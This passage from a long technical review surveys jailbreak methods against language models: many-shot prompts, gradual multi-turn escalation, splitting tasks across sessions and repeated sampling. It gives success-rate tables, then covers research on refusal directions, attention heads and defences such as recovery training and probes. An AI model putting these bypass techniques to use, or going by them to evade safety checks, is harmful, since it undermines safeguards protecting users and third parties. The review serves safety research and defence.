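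Checking a claim outside the conversation would address the cause more directly than training a model to be suspicious. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes. If a model is open to everyone, the developer still has to decide how much weight it should give an unverified claim.

### Many examples in a long context

A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its context without any change to its weights. An attacker can exploit this by filling a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The model's tendency to continue the pattern then competes with its tendency to refuse. The attacker needs a model that accepts long prompts, but doesn't need access to its weights.

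The number of examples could matter a great deal. Suppose a hypothetical model is 999 times as likely to refuse a request as to comply, and each example multiplies the odds of compliance by 1.05. After 10 examples, the model still refuses 99.8% of the time. After about 142, it is equally likely to comply or refuse. A test with a handful of examples would find almost no effect, even though the model is vulnerable to longer prompts. Real models may not respond equally to each extra example, so the bypass's success rate could rise more slowly or level off.

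This is why we can learn little about long prompts from Franco's low rates for fixed disguises. One of those disguises used only a few examples, not hundreds. The commitment result in the Wharton experiment shows that even one earlier answer can matter, but the model had written that answer itself, and the next request was closely related.

Developers can train on prompts of this kind, limit context length, or run a classifier on the whole prompt before the model processes it. A length limit also removes the long contexts that people use for books, legal files and large programs.

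### Gradual escalation over several turns

In a gradual attack, each message asks for only slightly more than the one before. By the time the conversation reaches the harmful request, the context contains several of the model's own cooperative answers. The attack exploits autoregressive consistency and, if the safety training consisted mainly of single requests, mismatched generalization as well.

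*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report Cisco published in May 2026, compared single prompts with multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. It used 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for multi-turn attacks. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn attack |
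|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

A model's score on single prompts poorly predicted its score in conversation. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 looked about equally safe on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often over several turns. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved its multi-turn failure rate.

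The table doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns. Cisco used different sets of prompts for the two tests, and many of the single prompts already contained a disguise, which may explain why all three Nova models did worse on single prompts. The team also chose difficult prompts and tested the models without the filters that a finished product might have. The report reuses success labels from Cisco's testing without rechecking them, so the same commercial interest applies.

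Gradual escalation had the lowest success rate of the five multi-turn strategies, at 20.0% averaged over the models, while role-play had the highest, at 29.9%. The other three were ambiguous context, new framings after a refusal, and splitting up the information. All five let the attacker respond to the model's answers, and this may matter more than gradual escalation.

Other tests found that extra turns help attackers. In an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, described in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks, messages that looked harmless separately became effective as part of a conversation. But a longer conversation also gives the attacker more attempts, so a fair test would give single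 prompts the same number of tries. *MT-JailBench* warns that one multi-turn method may beat another simply because it had a larger search budget.

Press coverage has made the Cisco result sound more specific than it is. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* relays a report that Cisco's researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The article gives success rates of 8% to 88%, but this range matches the May tests, which covered many kinds of harm, so it isn't a success rate for questions about biological weapons.

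A model can resist escalation only if it judges each request in light of the whole conversation early enough. In one log Talos recovered, someone with little programming knowledge asked for tools to stress-test a home network. The model objected repeatedly once it was clear from the conversation that the target was not a home network, but by then it had already written the basic attack tool.

### Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts

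An attacker can split the text of one request within a single prompt, or split a project into separate tasks. These two methods produce very different results.

When a harmful request is split into pieces within one prompt, the model has to put them together to answer. A capable model can then recognise the request as harmful, just as it could with a decoded one. Such splitting was among the fixed disguises that almost never worked on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

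An attacker can keep a project's harmful purpose out of the model's context by splitting the work across sessions. Each session contains an ordinary task, such as writing a small piece of software, and the attacker combines the results elsewhere. The model may judge every request correctly and still contribute to something harmful. Refusing such requests would mean refusing the same tasks from everyone else, so more safety training on single conversations can't solve the problem by itself.

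Cisco Talos found that attackers used this technique effectively, spreading risky work over several sessions and files. One group built a platform that described each task in neutral language to AI agents that lacked the full operational context. The attackers needed only ordinary access and the knowledge to divide the project and reassemble it. Talos noted more generally that skilled attackers got far more out of the models than novices did.

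The most direct defence is to look for patterns across an account's sessions. This requires the provider to keep and examine more user data, and an attacker can respond by using several accounts or providers.

### Repeated sampling

A model that refuses nearly every time can still fail if the attacker keeps asking. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is 0.001, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success. About 3,000 attempts would raise that to 95%. If the developer reduced p to 0.0001, the chance of success in 1,000 attempts would fall to 9.5%, but 10,000 attempts would bring it back to 63%.

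Repeated sampling exploits the randomness of token-by-token generation and any remaining chance that the model will comply. An attacker only needs to be able to send many requests, and can reword them to add variety. In the comparison test by Struppek and colleagues, this reached an 83% success rate after 115 attempts on DeepSeek-R1, a weakly protected model. If all the requests had been equally hard, that would correspond to a success chance of only about 1.5% per attempt.

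However, the formula is limited because requests aren't equally hard. Suppose one request in ten has a 1% chance of success per attempt and the other nine have no chance. The average is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 attempts the attacker succeeds on about 10% of requests, not the 63% given by the formula. Researchers need the success rate for each request, not just the average, to predict the effect of repeated attempts.

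Attackers can also learn from each refusal, so later attempts build on earlier ones. In Franco's tests, an uncensored open model wrote the prompts without a human expert, and repeated rewriting and tree search succeeded on 5% to 9% of requests. The rewriting attack could try up to 96 prompts per request. Early attempts mattered most. In the tree searches against the two Fable models, the first of three rounds produced just over half of the successes. This would make sense if some requests were easy to reframe and others failed on nearly every attempt.

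Limits on the number of requests and suspensions for repeated violations make this attack harder, but they don't apply to someone running an open-weight model. Reducing the chance of success on each attempt helps in both settings, but unless that chance falls to zero, the attacker can compensate by making more attempts.

### Which families have weakened?

Models from 2026 have improved most clearly against fixed disguises, at least among the leading closed models that have been tested. Attacks that adapt to the model's replies or give a plausible reason for the request still work, though success rates vary widely between models. Opening control has become less effective only where providers have removed the feature it relies on.

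| Family | Main weakness | Access needed | What blunts it | Position on 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the answer's opening | Shallow safety alignment | Open weights or prefilling | Removing prefilling; training models to recover | Blocked on the newest Claude models; strong on open-weight models |
| Machine-optimized strings | Lack of robustness in the model or filter | Weights or many queries | Training on known strings; spotting searches | Still able to get past a deployed classifier |
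| Role-play, persuasion and claims of permission | Competing objectives; claims the model can't check | Chat | Reasoning about intent; verifying users | Fixed role-play weakened; persuasion varies by model; claims of permission common in practice |
| Encodings and less common languages | Mismatched generalization | Chat | Broader training; judging the decoded request | Known encodings much weaker; elaborate ciphers and languages less certain |
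| Many examples in a long context | Competing objectives and pattern continuation | Long prompts | Training on such prompts; checking the whole prompt | A few examples weakened; little evidence on hundreds |
| Gradual escalation | Autoregressive consistency and mismatched generalization | Chat | Judging the whole conversation | Still works, with large differences between models |
| Splitting a task | Purpose missing from the context | Chat, often over several sessions | Monitoring across sessions | Splitting within one prompt weakened; splitting across sessions still works |
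| Repeated sampling | Randomness and a remaining chance of compliance | Many attempts | Limits on attempts; a lower chance per attempt | Still works, especially when attackers adapt |

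## What happens inside the model when a refusal fails?

When a model complies with a harmful request, the answer alone often doesn't show whether the network failed to represent the harm, or represented it but the model still didn't refuse. Researchers with access to the model's internal calculations can sometimes tell, and they have found both cases.

### Directions in activation space

While a network processes a token, it keeps a long list of numbers for that token, called activations, and each layer adds to them. We can treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Real models use thousands of dimensions, but a list of only two numbers could be plotted on graph paper.

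Suppose harmless requests cluster around the point (1, 3) and harmful ones around (5, 3). The arrow from the first cluster to the second is a direction in activation space, and it points right. The further right a request lies, the more it resembles the harmful ones. A request's height might encode something unrelated, such as its language.

Measuring where requests lie shows only a correlation, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. To test for a causal effect, researchers change the activations and check whether the answer changes. One way to do this is steering, which means pushing the activations along a chosen direction. Researchers compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

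### From one refusal direction to several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that in each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, a single direction in the activations has a strong causal effect on refusal. Erasing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction hardly changed most scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so refusal seems fairly separate from the models' other abilities.

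Even in these models, one direction didn't account for every refusal. Without that direction, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% with the default one. For the 70B version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Something else in the Llama-2 models could evidently still produce refusals. The system prompt made little difference to the Qwen models.

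Arditi and colleagues also examined how a machine-optimized string affects the signal along the refusal direction. They ran Qwen 1.8B on each of 128 harmful requests alone, with the optimized string, and with a random string of the same length. The signal stayed high with the random string but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the optimized one. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and the heads that normally contribute most to this signal shifted their attention from the request to the optimized string. The comparison shows that the string changed the model's activations, but not that this change alone caused the model to comply. It also covers only one string and one small model.

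The same pattern appears with other attacks. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Surface Alignment* that jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal signal. They trained models to refuse even when the refusal direction was randomly erased, and attack success fell by about 95% across four model families. The training also included answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, so erasing the direction may not account for the whole improvement.

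Later work found that refusal involves more than a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions, forming a cone, can control refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. But steering along any of these directions had much the same effect, increasing both wanted and unwanted refusals.

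These findings are compatible if the directions share a common part. Suppose two directions each combine equal amounts of a shared core and a part of their own, with all three parts at right angles to one another. The cosine between the two directions is then only 0.5, but a step of length 1 along either moves the activations 0.71 along the core. The study gives a similar explanation, in which a shared core controls whether the model refuses and smaller parts specific to each category shape how it words the refusal.

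### Harmfulness and refusal are separate signals

Arditi and colleagues found their direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Since the models refused nearly all of the harmful requests and accepted the harmless ones, the direction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. The researchers acknowledged that its meaning was unclear.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, they included harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that the models refused. At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model went on to refuse it. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers, the activations grouped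 by whether the model would refuse.

That evidence is correlational, so the team also ran a causal test. After each harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The harmfulness result is the more convincing of the two. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may just make words typical of refusals, including "No", more likely. If so, a "No" under refusal steering doesn't show whether the model's judgement of the request stayed the same. But a general push towards refusal can't explain why the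 harmfulness direction produced "Certainly".

Other models also show this separation. *HARC* (2026) found it in five model families. In GPT-OSS, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured an angle of about 81 degrees between the two directions (a cosine of 0.16). Harmful and harmless requests lay about five standard deviations apart along the harmfulness direction. If both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a cutoff halfway between them would misclassify only about 0.6% of requests. But the paper found that refusal depended specifically on harm in only two of its four models, and it had causal evidence for only one of them. In a third model, refusal seemed to depend on moral content more broadly.

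### Does recognising harm lead to refusal?

If a model's signals for recognising harm and for refusing are separate, it might recognise harm without refusing. Wu, Xie and colleagues (*Knowing without Acting*, 2026) tested this by estimating one direction for each signal. In the early layers of three open models, the two were almost opposite, with a cosine of about −0.9. In later layers, they were about as unrelated as random directions.

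They then steered the models along each direction. The recognition test used 100 prompts that could be read as either innocent or harmful, and the refusal test used 100 ordinary harmless requests.

| Model | Harmful readings after boosting recognition | Share of those readings that led to refusal | Harmless requests refused after boosting refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 9.5% | 96% |
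| Mistral-7B | 74% | 93.2% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 93.8% | 18% |

When steering made Llama treat a prompt as harmful, it usually wrote dark or harmful content with a warning attached instead of refusing. In Mistral and Qwen, recognizing harm nearly always led to refusal. Two directions at right angles can still be closely linked, because a later layer can respond to a signal along one by adding a signal along the other. The angle between the recognition and refusal directions therefore can't show how strongly recognition influences refusal.

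In another test, Wu and colleagues disabled the attention heads most important for refusal and then strongly boosted recognition. The answers became more toxic, but the refusal rate stayed at zero. This suggests that recognition has no other route to refusal once those heads are disabled, but it doesn't show that recognition and refusal work independently in an intact model.

### How few parts does refusal depend on?

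Refusal seems to depend on a small share of a network's parts. Besides attention heads, each layer contains an MLP block, which processes each token's activations separately and consists of many small units called neurons.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) switched off the attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Disabling a modest number sharply raised the rate of harmful answers. In one example, Llama-3 refused a request when intact but complied when 50 of its 1,024 heads were off. This is evidence that those heads helped cause the refusals, but disabling many heads also damages a model generally. With 200 heads off, one Qwen model replied vaguely that it didn't understand the request in 46% of its answers.

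Huang and colleagues found these heads mainly in the middle and upper layers. They report that *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) placed them mainly in early layers. The two studies may be finding different stages of the same process, since the earlier one emphasises heads that extract safety-relevant information from the request, while Huang's method selects heads that contribute directly to the refusal signal.

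*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) took versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma that had been fine-tuned on examples and compared them with versions that had also had preference training. Copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons, 3% to 6% of each model's total, from the preference-trained version into the other recovered over 90% of the safety gain. Copying the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a significantly smaller effect. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) report that changing a single neuron can be enough to bypass a model's safety training.

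Such searches can miss parts of a model that take over only when others are disabled. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) studied ten models that process both images and text. It first looked for neurons whose activity correlated with refusal, then intervened on each one and compared the effect with that of 300 control neurons. After finding the first set, it repeated the whole search to look for neurons that could take over. A refusal mechanism may therefore be spread across more of the model than a single search suggests.

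### Training changes where refusal happens

The concentration also depends on how developers train the model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen and colleagues examined models they had trained on refusals, on refusals with reasoning, or with the preference method ORPO. They swapped activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts to measure how much each part of a model affected refusal.

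| Base model | Refusals only | Refusals with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One attention head that works against refusal | One late MLP block that promotes it | Spread over MLP blocks |
| Gemma-2-9B | Spread evenly | Uneven, mainly in MLP blocks | Spread evenly |
| Qwen3-8B | Mainly MLP blocks that promote refusal | Mainly an MLP block that works against it | Mainly MLP blocks that promote refusal |

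In all three models, training with reasoning produced a refusal direction unlike those from the other two methods. But the base model also mattered, so we can't infer from the training method alone where refusal will be concentrated. The ranking of the most important parts is also uncertain in Gemma, where resampling the data changed it considerably for two of the three methods.

Huang and colleagues argue that spreading refusal over more attention heads makes a model harder to bypass. They trained four models on more refusals while randomly switching off half the heads. Before this training, four kinds of attack produced harmful answers from three of the models 38% to 100% of the time. Afterwards, each attack succeeded at most 2% of the time on those models, but one still succeeded 21% of the time on the fourth.

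Nguyen's Gemma results suggest that spreading refusal across many parts of the model isn't enough to prevent jailbreaks. Refusal was spread evenly after both ordinary refusal training and ORPO, yet a large set of jailbreak prompts succeeded 44.2% of the time after ordinary training and 3.4% after ORPO. ORPO also made Gemma refuse 31.6% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. After training with reasoning, Gemma refused only 0.8% of those harmless prompts, but jailbreaks succeeded 38.6% of the time. How strongly a model tends to refuse seems to matter at least as much as how many of its parts produce the refusal.

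### Tracing one jailbreak in Claude

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) followed a single partly successful jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that newer ones have since replaced. Studying one case can show how a refusal fails from one token to the next, which averages over many prompts can't. The researchers broke the network's activity into features, which are patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They mapped which features contributed to each token, then tested parts of the map by strengthening or suppressing features.

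The prompt contained a word puzzle whose answer was the name of a weapon, followed by a request for instructions to make the weapon. The model solved the puzzle without first combining the pieces of the name into the concept of the weapon. Its features for each piece influenced the output separately, so it could not detect anything harmful until it had written the name.

Even then, the model didn't refuse. Features for the weapon and for a request for instructions were both active, but the network hadn't connected them into a request to make the weapon. To test this explanation, the researchers artificially activated a feature for making the weapon as soon as the name appeared, at ten times its later level. This could make the model refuse immediately. Strengthening more general features for the weapon raised the chance of refusal to 6% at most.

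The model made the connection only after it had begun its answer by restating the request. By then, features for making the weapon had reached about 80% of their level for a direct request, but the model still had only about a 5% chance of beginning a refusal. Grammar and consistency then favoured finishing the sentence, a local case of autoregressive consistency. The model gave some harmful information before refusing at the start of the next sentence. Discouraging sentence breaks made the jailbreak somewhat more effective.

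The method only partly explains this delay. When the researchers suppressed the features for a new sentence while holding the model's attention patterns fixed, the model mostly refused, just without the word "However". When they let the attention patterns change, it went on complying. Attention patterns therefore play an important part in the refusal, but the maps don't show how those patterns arise. The researchers also expect other jailbreaks to work through different mechanisms.

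The tendency to complete a sentence grammatically can also prolong a refusal. In a follow-up that Anthropic presents as preliminary, Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, spelled out the weapon's name more obviously. Claude refused, and it still refused when they changed the question to a harmless one about detecting the weapon, which it wrongly described as a request to create the weapon. When they suppressed the features for refusing, Claude described the question correctly. Apparently, once it had started to refuse, it completed the sentence with something it would normally refuse to do. Chen and Lindsey couldn't tell from their map why the refusal started.

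### When a model detects harm and continues

A model that detects harm but still complies needs a stronger link between detection and refusal more than it needs further examples of harmful requests. In an invented example, a model detects the harm in 75% of jailbreak prompts but still complies with 80% of those, and it always complies when it detects nothing. The attack success rate is then

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.85

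Raising detection to 95% lowers the rate only to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.81. Keeping detection at 75% but reducing compliance after detection to 20% lowers it to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.40.

Some models seem to represent a request as harmful internally and still comply with it. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from Qwen2's own harmfulness signal and tested it on persuasion prompts that had jailbroken the model. It flagged 75% of them as harmful, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, flagged 17.8%. The signal also survived when the researchers retrained models to accept harmful requests, so such retraining evidently removes refusals without removing the information that should trigger them.

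Developers could use this signal in a monitor outside the model or train the model to act on it. *HARC* takes the training approach, linking the harmfulness and refusal directions both in the prompt and during the answer. Signals during the answer matter because harm sometimes becomes detectable only then. In the Claude example, a check before the first token would have found no representation of the weapon.

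Even when a signal is readable, the model may not use it, and an attacker may be able to weaken it. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal stayed high under only some kinds of jailbreak. According to *HARC*, jailbreaks can suppress both directions before the answer begins, and strengthening the link from detection to refusal can't help if the attack has already prevented detection.

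## Can a model be trained to stop partway through a harmful answer?

Training can teach a small open model to break off a harmful answer and refuse, and a few hundred examples are enough to make a large difference. The protection works best when the harmful text appears where it did in training. It weakens when that text is longer or comes later, and it does almost nothing against some other attacks. Newer methods fix some of these weaknesses, but several also make the model less capable or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

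### Recovery training

Recovery training supplies the case that ordinary safety data leave out, in which the model has already started to comply. Each example consists of a harmful request, the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. Qi and colleagues built these examples artificially. Training minimises

α × E[−log p(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] + (1 − α) × E[−log p(y′ | x′)]

In the first term, x is a harmful request, h₁ to hₖ are the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and r is a refusal. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model learns to refuse after harmful text without learning to write that text. Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term trains the model on harmless requests x′ and the answers y′ it gave before this training, to keep its ordinary behaviour the same. The weight α was 0.2.

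These examples also avoid gradient concentration. If the refusal begins after 50 harmful tokens, the model assigns a low probability to token 51, so the gradient is large there too.

Qi and colleagues applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
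| Machine-optimized string, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Machine-optimized string, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training examples contained no optimized strings or unusual sampling settings, so the last three rows show that the benefit extends to other attacks. The benefit is smaller for these attacks, especially for optimized strings on HEx-PHI, where the success rate fell only by half. A prefilled opening closely resembles the training examples, whereas an optimized string stays in the prompt and may keep making a refusal less likely throughout the answer.

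When a model stops partway through a harmful answer it wrote itself, the user has already read the part before the stop, and these percentages don't account for this. The problem doesn't arise when the attacker wrote the harmful opening and the model adds only a refusal.

### When the harmful text comes later

Recovery examples always put the harmful text at the start of the answer. Lyu and colleagues tested whether a model trained on these examples had learned to stop harmful text anywhere in an answer or only at the start. Their insertion test cuts off a refusal at a random point, adds the first tokens of a harmful answer, and has the model continue. If autoregressive consistency causes the failure, the inserted text should be able to redirect the answer even after many tokens of refusal.

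They further trained three copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat: one on plain refusals, one on refusals that follow 50-token harmful openings, and one on refusals that follow 50 harmful tokens inserted at an especially difficult point. The table shows attack success rates on HEx-PHI for harmful text of two lengths.

| Further training | Opening, 25 tokens | Opening, 100 tokens | Inserted, 25 tokens | Inserted, 100 tokens |
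|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from difficult insertions | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

After training to recover from harmful openings, 25 tokens of harmful text worked nearly five times as often when inserted later in the answer as when placed at the start. With 100 tokens, the ratio was only about 1.6. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the training transfers poorly. That seems harsh, since at both lengths it still blocked most of the insertions that worked after training on plain refusals. They also trained on openings of one fixed length, while Qi and colleagues varied the length and mixed in plain refusals, which might have helped the model generalize.

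Insertion adds little new threat by itself, because anyone who can place text in the middle of an answer can also write its opening, and the two attacks worked equally well against the model trained on plain refusals. But answers can take this form even when an attacker writes no part of them, as some of Claude Fable 5.1's did in Franco's persuasion tests.

The scoring is crude because an attack counted as successful if the model's next 50 tokens contained no stock refusal phrase. The training taught the models to produce such phrases, so the score may favour the trained models over one that stops in some other way. It also doesn't show whether the model returned to the harmful answer after those 50 tokens.

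### Choosing the hardest case

The third copy learned through what Lyu and colleagues call adversarial safety alignment. Like adversarial training, it has an inner search for the worst case and an outer step that trains the model to handle it:

minimise E[−log p(r | τ*)], where τ* is the τ in A that maximises Φ(τ)

Here τ is a harmful request together with a partial answer that has just turned harmful, and A is a set of such states. The score Φ measures how strongly the model prefers to continue the harm:

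Φ(τ) = H(τ) − R(τ)

H is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the next part of the harmful answer. R is the same average for the most likely of four stock refusal openings.

Suppose that after harmful text at one point in a refusal, the model gives a typical harmful token a probability of 0.5 and a typical refusal token 0.4. Φ is then log(0.5 / 0.4), or about 0.22. If the probabilities at another point are 0.6 and 0.05, Φ is about 2.48. Training uses the second state because the model is less likely to recover from it on its own.

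The program tries 32 random insertion points for each request, selects the one with the highest Φ, and trains the model to write the full refusal from there. It repeats the search with the updated model at each step, since the hardest point can change as the model improves. Harmless examples make up half of each batch. The search maximises Φ while the training minimises a different quantity, the refusal loss, so this isn't strictly the usual min-max problem. Lyu and colleagues describe the method as a practical stand-in for breaking harmful consistency directly.

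Training on inserted text could explain much of the drop from 18.4% to 2.7%, even without the search. The experiment didn't include a model trained on insertions at random points without selecting the hardest, so the search's contribution is unknown.

Results on two newer models suggest that recovering from openings and recovering from insertions are partly separate skills. For Gemma-2-9B, training on difficult insertions instead of openings lowered the success rate of 25-token insertions from 13.2% to 0.3%, but raised that of 25-token openings from 7.1% to 13.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of insertions fell from 18.3% to 1.9%, while that of openings barely changed. A developer would probably want to train on both kinds of example.

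The method also helped against attacks the model hadn't been trained on. Success rates fell from 34.5% on the original Llama-2-7B-Chat to 2.5% for optimized strings, and from 7.5% to 1.0% for an attack that keeps rewriting its prompt. These tests didn't include a model trained on openings alone, so they don't show whether insertion training adds any protection against such attacks.

### Practising without the refusal signal

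Recovery training can fail badly against attacks that disguise the request. Xie and colleagues address this by making refusal harder during training. They randomly remove the refusal direction while the model learns to refuse. If h is a token's activations and r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, removal gives

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Each layer has a 50% chance of being selected, and each token in a selected layer has a 50% chance of losing its refusal signal. The model therefore has to learn other ways to refuse. Jailbreak prompts tend to weaken the same signal, so removing it imitates their effect without requiring examples of the prompts.

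The training also includes recovery from harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens. Xie and colleagues left out one part of the training at a time to measure each part's effect on Llama-3-8B. The table shows attack success rates.

| Training | Harmful opening | Request disguised as code | Optimized string |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 86.8% | 87.1% | 24% |
| Plain refusals | 82.7% | 58.8% | 62% |
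| Recovery examples | 3.0% | 46.7% | 50% |
| Random removal of the refusal signal | 83.7% | 5.2% | 50% |
| Both | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2% |

Recovery examples protected the model from harmful openings, and random removal protected it from requests disguised as code, but neither helped much with the other problem. Only the two together stopped optimized strings. Recovery training alone made the model more vulnerable to those strings, although that test used at most 100 requests.

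On Mistral-7B, however, the combined method still failed on 73.5% of requests disguised as code, compared with 86.5% for the original model and 92.5% after recovery training. The method generalized well to harmful requests in five languages other than English, including Tamil and Malayalam. For Llama-3-8B, the success rates of these requests fell from between 20% and 29% to below 1% in all five languages.

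### Ordering the lessons by difficulty

The curriculum training of Kumar and colleagues includes no attacks at all, so every jailbreak they tried was unlike its training data. To order its pairs of safe and unsafe answers from easy to hard, the method has the untrained model answer each request, then computes

m = cos(model's answer, safe answer) − cos(model's answer, unsafe answer)

Each cosine measures how similar two answers are in meaning, using a separate program that converts text into a list of numbers. A high m marks an easy pair, because the model already answers much as it should. Within each of the three training stages, the pool of available pairs grows roughly with the square root of elapsed time, so harder pairs are added more and more slowly. About half of a stage's pairs are available a quarter of the way through it.

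Across three models, the average success rate of five attacks was 20.9%, compared with 37.4% after ordinary DPO on the same data. Optimized strings became much less effective. On Yi-1.5-9B, for example, their success rate fell from 16.4% to 2.7%. When the attack used another model to rewrite the prompt, the difference on Llama-3-8B was too small to distinguish from chance.

The gains also extended to subjects that were rare in the training data. Requests about malware and cyberattacks made up only 2.1% of it, but the rate of harmful answers to them fell from 24.2% to 3.8%. However, the curriculum is weaker than recovery training at teaching a model to stop, since prefilling still worked on up to 29% of requests. This may be because the training includes no refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer. The two methods change different things, so a developer could try combining them.

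The main tests used models without their original guardrails. On models that still had them, the curriculum left harmful answers to plain requests about as rare as before or slightly rarer. The large gains in the main tests therefore don't indicate how much the curriculum would add to a finished product.

### Prompting a fresh judgement during the answer

A model may already be able to recognise that its answer has become harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* uses this ability without changing the model's weights. Its simpler version pauses the answer at intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy of the conversation. At the end of the copy, it adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, as though a new answer were about to begin, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software shows it to the user and ends the answer. Otherwise,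 it discards the copy and the original answer continues.

The second version reads the activations at the added marker without waiting for the model to write anything. It computes a weighted sum of them, called a linear probe, and stops the answer if the sum passes a threshold. The weights came from about 30,000 harmful and harmless conversations, with answers cut to 500 tokens.

The researchers tested both versions on harmful openings much longer than those in recovery training. After 500 harmful tokens, the original Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of requests on any of four test sets. A recovery-trained version refused 47% to 61%, and the version that prompts a new start refused 79% to 94%. The probe stopped nearly 100%, and it kept working after 2,500 tokens, five times the length of the answers used to train it.

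The probe also did well against attacks through the prompt. Four such attacks succeeded on Gemma more than half the time on average, and the probe cut that rate to 2%. Recovery training barely helped against these attacks. One of them, which evolves readable prompts, succeeded 94% of the time on the recovery-trained model and 92% on the original.

This is also the only one of these methods with results on a leading closed model, though an older one, Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025. That model refused fewer than 25% of requests after a 100-token harmful opening. With the method that prompts a new start, it refused over 95% even after 500 tokens. The method depends on how well the model already refuses harmful requests, so it was less effective on a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training. The probe also worked on the DeepSeek model, which suggests that the model represented the harm but did not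 reliably refuse.

Neither version trains the model, so these results show more about what a model can recognise than about what it has learned to do by itself. The probe adds only about 25 milliseconds per check, even in long answers, but whoever runs the model has to build it in. An attacker who knew about the probe could also search for text that keeps its score low, which would be a harder test than attacks aimed only at getting past a refusal.

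### Deciding before the answer begins

*ShallowDefend* tries to prevent a harmful answer from starting by having the model assess the request and commit to a decision first. Deliberative alignment also has the model reason before it responds, but in *ShallowDefend* the decision is a label, such as "comply" or "refuse", that a program can read.

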